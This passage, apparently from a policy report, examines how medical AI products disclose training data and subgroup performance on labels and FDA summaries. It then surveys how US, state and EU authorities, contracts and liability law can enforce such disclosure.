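General-purpose model cards follow a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% gave the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards and found that nearly 68% had no information on training data. It also found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a complete card is weak evidence of a good model. These cards are mostly not for medical products, and no regulator reviewed them.

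CHAI's public registry could eventually supply model cards for medical AI to audit, but Fierce Healthcare reports that a listing there does not mean anyone has validated the model.

### Not collected, not published, or wrong

A blank on a label can mean that the maker never collected the information or that it collected the information but kept it out of the public file, and a filled-in entry can be wrong. These failures need different remedies, but most audits cannot show which one occurred.

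Makers sometimes have no figure to disclose because they never collected the data. Some summaries show this. In the 2024 files, the race of 72.8% of patients was unknown for TRAQinform IQ, a cancer imaging product, and of 60% for HeartKey Rhythm, a heart monitoring product. An auditor who checks only whether a summary mentions race would give both makers credit. More often the summary has no entry, and a hospital that asks the vendor for the figure will get nothing because none exists. The hospital then has to run its own test or go without.

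Muralidharan and colleagues found a link to a scientific publication in only 13 of 692 summaries. Lin and colleagues searched the literature for nearly the same devices and found related papers for 272. Much of the evidence was therefore public, but not where a buyer would look first. A buyer can ask the vendor for it or search by product name.

Even a careful scoring scale can fail to distinguish makers who don't know an answer from makers who can't disclose it. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, which tested the survey that Fehr and colleagues later adapted, gives both "don't know" and "not able to disclose" a score of 0.

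Audits check whether an entry is present, so a false figure scores as well as a true one. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether the information is correct. Aidoc's card lists "None" under known biases but gives no data on race, and many codebooks would accept that entry. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly one-fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised with capabilities outside their cleared indications. A reader can catch that error by comparing the brochure with the clearance. An inflated sensitivity figure is harder to detect without an outside test, such as those at Michigan and Emory.

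Audits contain errors too. Almarie and colleagues' device list describes a neurology product, the REMI AI Discrete Detection Module, as detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. For DermaSensor, a skin cancer device, the listed shares of White, Black and Asian patients add up to 113%. A reader would have to open the device's summary to tell whether the maker or the auditors made the second mistake.

### What the public file leaves out

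The maker usually drafts the public summary, and FDA posts only what it calls "releasable information", leaving out most of the application. Li and colleagues report that the average summary is 11 pages long, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. A maker may have given FDA's reviewers results by race that the summary omits.

Makers may also tell customers more than they tell the public, in a manual or under a confidentiality agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, customers get this information in the instructions for use. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers about what they would want from those instructions, and found that the groups had different priorities. Lin and colleagues checked the instructions for the American devices and report finding nothing relevant to the audit,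 which suggests that the manuals do not contain unpublished subgroup results.

This makes the audits much weaker evidence of what makers tested. At least 3.6% of makers recorded race, but the true share could be much higher. The audits are still nearly as good as evidence of what a hospital can learn before negotiating with a vendor. Confidentiality does not explain the whole gap. FDA includes results for 21 groups in its own example summary, so the agency evidently sees no obstacle to publishing such results.

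### A checklist for one label

A hospital reviewer can work through these eight questions with the label, the FDA summary and a calculator.

| Question | A usable answer | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Which version does this describe? | Name, version, date and FDA number | Ask for the document for the version on offer |
| What does the software find, in whom and when? | Condition, patients and moment of prediction | Do not compare its figures with another product's |
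| How many test patients had the condition, and how many did not? | Two counts | Treat every percentage as unsupported |
| Who or what decided the right answer? | A named test, or clinicians and their number | Ask, since billing codes may be the source |
| Do the test patients resemble ours? | Age, sex, race, sites, equipment, and the share unknown | Test locally before use |
| How did it do in the groups we treat? | Cases detected out of cases present, for each group | Ask for the counts |
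| Do the numbers agree? | Shares total about 100%, and the same figure appears throughout | Ask the maker to correct it |
| Has anyone outside the company tested it? | A paper or a hospital's results, with the version | Search by product name |

For every blank, the reviewer should ask the vendor one more thing: "Did you not collect this, or are you not publishing it?"

The summary for Tempus ECG-AF (FDA clearance K233549) is better than most. Almarie and colleagues coded the system's purpose as detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an electrocardiogram. Its sensitivity is 31% and its specificity 92%. Of the test patients, 56% were women, 82% were White, 11% Black, 3% Asian, 4% of another race and 1% of unknown race (the racial shares total 101% because of rounding). Readers can therefore compare the test patients with their own, at least by sex and race.

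The question about timing takes more work to answer because "detect" could mean finding an irregular rhythm already present in the trace or forecasting one that has yet to appear. A sensitivity of 31% would be alarming for finding a rhythm that is present but perhaps useful for forecasting one. The reviewer should check the indications for use to determine which meaning applies before looking at any other figure.

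The performance figures imply that if 50 of 1,000 patients had the condition, the software would flag about 16 of them, miss about 34 and wrongly flag 76 others. About one in six flags would be correct. A negative result would lower a patient's risk only from 5% to 3.8%, so the hospital should not let clinicians treat it as reassurance.

The audit's table has no column for the number of patients, the reference standard, the confidence intervals or the results by group, so the reviewer has to look for these in the summary itself. How informative the racial shares are depends on the number of patients. Suppose the test had 4,000 patients, 5% of whom had the condition. It would have included 120 Asian patients, about 6 of them with the condition. If the software detected 2 of those 6, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 10% to 70%. A hospital with many Asian patients should ask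 Tempus how many Asian patients were in the test and how many of them had the condition. If the numbers are that small, it should test the software on its own past records before using it.

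## Enforcing disclosure

A vendor that refuses to tell a hospital how many Asian patients were in its test usually breaks no law. American authorities can act against a false statement on a label more easily than against an omission, and there appears to be no public case in which they penalised a company for leaving training data or subgroup results off a medical AI label. The closest is a 2024 settlement between Texas and a company that sold software for drafting clinical notes. From 2027, a purchase contract will often be a hospital's only way to get a label for a tool outside device law.

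### FDA's powers over devices

FDA has the most leverage before a device is sold. A reviewer who finds the proposed labelling inadequate can put a 510(k) submission on hold, ask for more information and ultimately refuse clearance, which keeps the product off the market. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often FDA has asked for subgroup results. The low disclosure rates in public summaries show that it has cleared hundreds of devices without requiring manufacturers to publish such results. Premarket review does not cover exempt decision support software, and FDA has generally not reviewed models that hospitals build for themselves.

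Special controls, the binding conditions for one type of class II device, are the strongest basis for a compulsory label. A product that does not meet them falls outside its class, and the maker cannot lawfully sell it without premarket approval. But they compel only the disclosures they specify. Gerke found that even among the few AI devices with their own labelling requirements, most did not give users a breakdown of the data by sex and race.

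Once a device is on sale, FDA enforces disclosure mainly through the ban on misbranding. A device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular, or if it lacks adequate directions for use. Under section 201(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, labelling can also mislead by omitting facts that are material in light of its other statements. Suppose a maker advertises 84% sensitivity "in adults" but knows that its own test found 60% in adults over 80. The device could be misbranded even if the 84% figure is accurate. The case for misbranding would be much weaker if the maker had never tested patients over 80.

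FDA usually starts with a warning letter. It can also seek a seizure, an injunction, criminal prosecution or civil penalties, which the Act caps at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding before adjustment for inflation. Only the federal government can enforce the Act, so a hospital or patient cannot sue under it. FDA's warning letters to AI companies have mostly concerned missing clearances. In February 2025, for example, it warned Exer Labs, whose software assesses how people move, for making claims that required a clearance the company did not have.

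### Binding standards or flexible guidance

Gerke argues that case-by-case requirements are not enough and that FDA needs labelling standards for all AI devices. The 2023 article opens with an invented patient, Alicia, a Black woman whose dermatologist uses new software to check her moles. The software misses an early melanoma because its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, and nothing in the labelling warned the dermatologist. Gerke adds that binding standards would also give makers certainty. The 2025 article urges FDA to write the standards "as quickly as possible".

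Device makers prefer guidance, which they can depart from when a product does not fit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned FDA in October 2026 that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI. Its letter concerned generative AI, where the case for flexibility is strongest because nobody has settled how to measure fabricated text. That case is weak for a product like the Disease X software, because a count of test patients by age and sex means the same thing for every such device, and a rule requiring it would not soon go out of date.

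Guidance also gives makers less stability than has been suggested. FDA issued two versions of its decision support guidance in January 2026 alone, whereas changing a regulation normally requires a proposal and a comment period. The main practical objection to Gerke's plan is that a general rule could take years. Adding a few demographic items to the special controls for each new device type would be quicker, but it would not change the controls for older types.

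### Section 1557 and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. It binds the organisations that use a tool, including hospitals, other providers and health insurers (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). Medicare payments now count as federal assistance, so the law covers nearly every hospital (DLA Piper, 2024). These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find (regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile).

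The Office for Civil Rights at HHS enforces the rule, after a complaint or through its own reviews. It usually seeks a voluntary agreement, and can cut off federal funds as a last resort. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* stresses that a hospital's liability does not depend on the developer's, and suggests a form for staff to complete each time they assess a tool. HHS wrote in the preamble to the 2024 rule that it would consider, among other things, whether the developer had given the hospital information about possible discrimination. A hospital that received no label can therefore argue that it had less to act on, which could discourage hospitals from asking for labels. The California Department of Justice, by contrast, told ONC that compliance becomes "much more difficult" without model cards.

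The rule does not cover uses such as billing, medical coding, staffing and patient scheduling when they are unrelated to clinical decisions, according to the National Law Review. It probably would not cover the no-show algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, which led clinics to double-book poorer patients. The duty to identify tools also depends on their inputs, so it would not have applied to the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted costs. Only the general ban on discrimination could apply to that algorithm.

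Two events in 2026 affected the rule. On 1 June HHS announced that a federal court in Mississippi had voided the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability, and the sex protections that the court's order left in place. The duties on decision tools therefore still stand. On 23 July HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" (unintended discriminatory effects) under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin.

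LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the July change is limited to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination and its means of enforcement from Title VI, and HHS did not explain how the change affects decision tools. Developers seldom intend their models to be biased, so if HHS reads section 1557 the same way, a tool that merely works worse in Black patients might not count as discriminatory. Hospitals would still have to identify tools that use race, and HHS says it will consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

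Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had by then removed several online compliance resources and begun a large reorganisation, which made its intentions less clear. There seems to have been no public enforcement case over a decision tool since.

### False claims about accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial claims whether or not the product is a medical device, and it need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Several of its cases concern facts that belong on a label, though none involved a hospital tool. In 2015 it settled with sellers of phone apps that claimed, without adequate evidence, to assess melanoma risk from photographs. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, of claiming that its product had no racial or gender bias and was trained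 on millions of faces, when the images came from about 100,000 people. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, while the FTC put its accuracy on general text at 53%.

The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order governing the company's future claims. The company faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation only if it breaks the order. The FTC also has little authority over non-profit organisations, so it could rarely act against a non-profit hospital that published a misleading label for its own model.

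State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and Texas has applied its law to clinical AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for clinicians. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company live patient data. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton found the figures "likely inaccurate".

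Texas and Pieces settled in 2024. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as The National Law Review notes, but Pieces paid nothing. For five years, the company must explain in its marketing what each accuracy measure means and how it calculated the result. Kelley Drye notes that Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The company must also document for customers the types of data and models used in training, the intended uses, the known limitations and the misuses that make errors more likely. Texas thus imposed on one company much of what HTI-1 required of record vendors. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, expects the state to check compliance periodically.

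Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that its rate was accurate. It also told The HIPAA Journal that the industry has no common scale for how severe a hallucination is. That is a fair point, because the rate depends on what counts as severe. The rate would also have been very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take clinicians 25,000 hours. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how many summaries people checked.

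The Texas case arose from an error rate that a vendor had advertised. If a competitor had published no error rate, the state would have had no such claim to test, so deception law can make it safer for vendors not to publish one.

### State AI laws

State AI laws mostly require providers to tell patients that they use AI, and few require anyone to disclose how well it works. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes states setting separate rules on chatbot disclosures, mental health tools and "ambient scribes", which draft notes from recorded conversations. A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. The attorney general enforces it, after giving the provider 60 days to correct a violation.

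California comes closer to requiring a label. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The law has no exception for medical products, but it does not require performance figures or patients' demographics, and it does not cover non-generative tools such as a sepsis model that only produces a score. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would require developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them documentation on training data, limits and bias testing. The legislature has postponed it from February to June 2026, so vendors should check its current text and date. A December 2025 executive order also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

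Older state laws apply too. The California Department of Justice issued a 2025 advisory on conduct that may already be illegal there. Its examples include AI-drafted patient notes that contain misleading information or racial stereotypes, and double-booking patients because software predicts that they are the type to miss appointments. That reading would cover the scheduling tool that the Section 1557 rule probably misses. Law360's *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* warns that health companies using other firms' AI may face consumer protection claims. These companies therefore have a reason to obtain the vendor's documentation even where no law requires the vendor to supply it.

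### European authorities

In the European Union, a hospital that buys a regulated device is entitled to instructions containing the information required by law. If any of it is missing, national authorities can order the maker to correct the instructions, restrict sales or withdraw the product. The notified body can suspend the maker's certificate, which stops new sales. Each country sets its own fines under the device regulation, so the fine for the same omission can vary.

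The AI Act will add much larger fines once its duties apply to medical devices, in August 2027 at the earliest. A maker that breaches them, including Article 13's duty to provide instructions, could pay up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two. An authority would still struggle to fine a maker for omitting subgroup results, because Article 13 requires them only "when appropriate". Hospitals that build software for their own use are exempt from much of the device regulation if they meet certain conditions. No European authority appears to have announced a fine over the label of an AI device.

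### Contracts, accreditation and registries

In the United States, hospitals can use purchase contracts to require disclosures that the law does not. Nonalgorithmic recommends a clause demanding the 31 source attributes at purchase and at each update, but such a clause achieves little if the vendor faces no penalty for ignoring it. The hospital should attach the completed label to the contract and have the vendor warrant that it is accurate. The contract should also state the remedy for breach, such as a reduced fee or the right to leave early. The best time to negotiate these terms is before signing or at renewal, since a hospital halfway through a five-year contract has little bargaining power. Small hospitals can negotiate through a group purchasing organisation, which buys for many hospitals at once.

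The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025 on the responsible use of AI, including governance, monitoring, bias assessment and the reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital cannot lose its accreditation for using a tool without a label. Hospitals rely on accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions, so if the Joint Commission made any of the guidance an accreditation standard, vendors would face the same request from thousands of customers.

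Public registries have weaker sanctions. CHAI can decline to list an incomplete card, and the American College of Radiology runs a searchable catalogue of imaging products, but a maker that stays out of both loses only some publicity. Independent laboratories, unlike registries, could test a maker's figures on patients outside the maker's own data. CHAI proposed a national network of them in 2024, but some members of Congress objected that CHAI's large member companies would judge their smaller rivals. No federal rule requires a maker to use such a laboratory.

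### Liability for an untrue label

A hospital that relied on a false label may be able to sue for breach of warranty, because in most states a seller's factual statement that forms part of the bargain is a binding promise. Many software contracts cap the damages or exclude such promises, which is another reason to attach the label. Competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed such a suit over a juice label even though FDA regulates those labels.

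An injured patient can sue the maker for failing to warn. Courts generally ask whether the maker adequately warned the doctor, so the label is central evidence. US federal law blocks most of these claims for devices with premarket approval, but generally not for devices cleared through a 510(k), as most AI devices are. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts will consider the software's labelling and instructions when deciding whether it was defective.

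The repeal of the source attributes also removes a legal risk for vendors. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a health record software company, paid $155 million to settle federal allegations that it had obtained certification by hiding its software's failings. A vendor that made up the information in its source attributes could have faced a similar claim while they were part of certification.

### Should labels be compulsory?

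The main argument for requiring disclosure is that a vendor can write one label for every buyer. California's attorney general made this argument against the repeal, and *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review by Michael Craige, the founder of a company called Precoh, makes it too. If a vendor needed 40 hours to write a label, and each of its 300 hospital customers needed 10 hours to get the same facts by letter and telephone, the hospitals together would spend 3,000 hours to save the vendor 40.

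With the same invented figures, the argument fails for a new company with two customers, which would spend 40 hours to save them 20. In its final rule, ONC argues that lower barriers to certification will bring more competition and give providers more choice. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms, but the size of those costs depends on what the rule requires. Aidoc needed only a few hours for its card because it already had the facts. New studies in more patient groups cost far more, and a rule can avoid that cost by accepting "not tested" as an answer. It could also exempt tools with only a few customers.

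A stronger objection is that vague entries can satisfy a legal disclosure requirement. The California Department of Justice concedes that hospitals cannot make much use of inadequate or misleading model cards, but replies that ONC should have revised them. Some revisions would be easy, such as requiring counts instead of adjectives. Craige proposes putting attributes in a machine-readable format with version numbers, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors can check them continuously. Software could then find blank or outdated entries, but could not verify a sensitivity figure.

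Opponents can also argue that a compulsory label gives false reassurance, because buyers may assume someone has approved the product. A line stating that no regulator has checked the figures would help, though nobody has tested whether buyers would notice it. Combining disclosure with inspection would be a better reply. Nonalgorithmic cites records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A vendor could not have reported that figure on a label it filled in before launch, and would have had little reason to volunteer it once it knew.

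### A sepsis alert in 2027

Suppose a 150-bed hospital in Texas uses a sepsis alert that came with its record software. The vendor has no FDA clearance for the alert and considers it exempt decision support. In March 2027 the hospital's AI committee asks the vendor which patients were in the training data, how the alert performed by age and race, and which inputs it uses. The vendor declines to answer.

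| Who | Can they demand the label? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| ONC | No, since the duty ended on 28 December 2026 | Nothing about this label |
| FDA | Only if it treats the alert as a device | Require a submission, including the labelling |
| HHS Office for Civil Rights | Not from the vendor | Ask the hospital how it tried to identify the inputs |
| Texas attorney general or FTC | Yes, as evidence, if they suspect a deceptive claim | Demand documents and seek an order |
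| The hospital | Only if its contract provides for it | Enforce the contract, or refuse to renew |
| A patient | No, apart from being told that AI is in use | Seek the documents in a lawsuit after an injury |

FDA has the strongest grounds to intervene. Its guidance on decision support suggests that an alert calling for urgent treatment is a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, and set special controls for products of that type. Prenosis therefore has to meet labelling conditions that the vendor in the example avoids by not applying for authorisation. However, FDA does not appear to have taken public action against the sepsis alerts that health record vendors already supply, so the committee should not count on FDA to intervene.

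Section 1557 requires the committee to make reasonable efforts to identify the alert's inputs, and the vendor's refusal to list them leaves it in a weak position. The committee should keep a copy of its request and the refusal as evidence of those efforts. It can also run the alert on past records and compare the results by age, sex and race, although a hospital of this size may have too few sepsis cases for a firm answer.

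If the hospital saved the attributes before the repeal took effect, it already has many of the answers. Otherwise, its next opportunity to get them is at contract renewal, and until then it has to decide whether to keep running an alert whose test results it has never seen.
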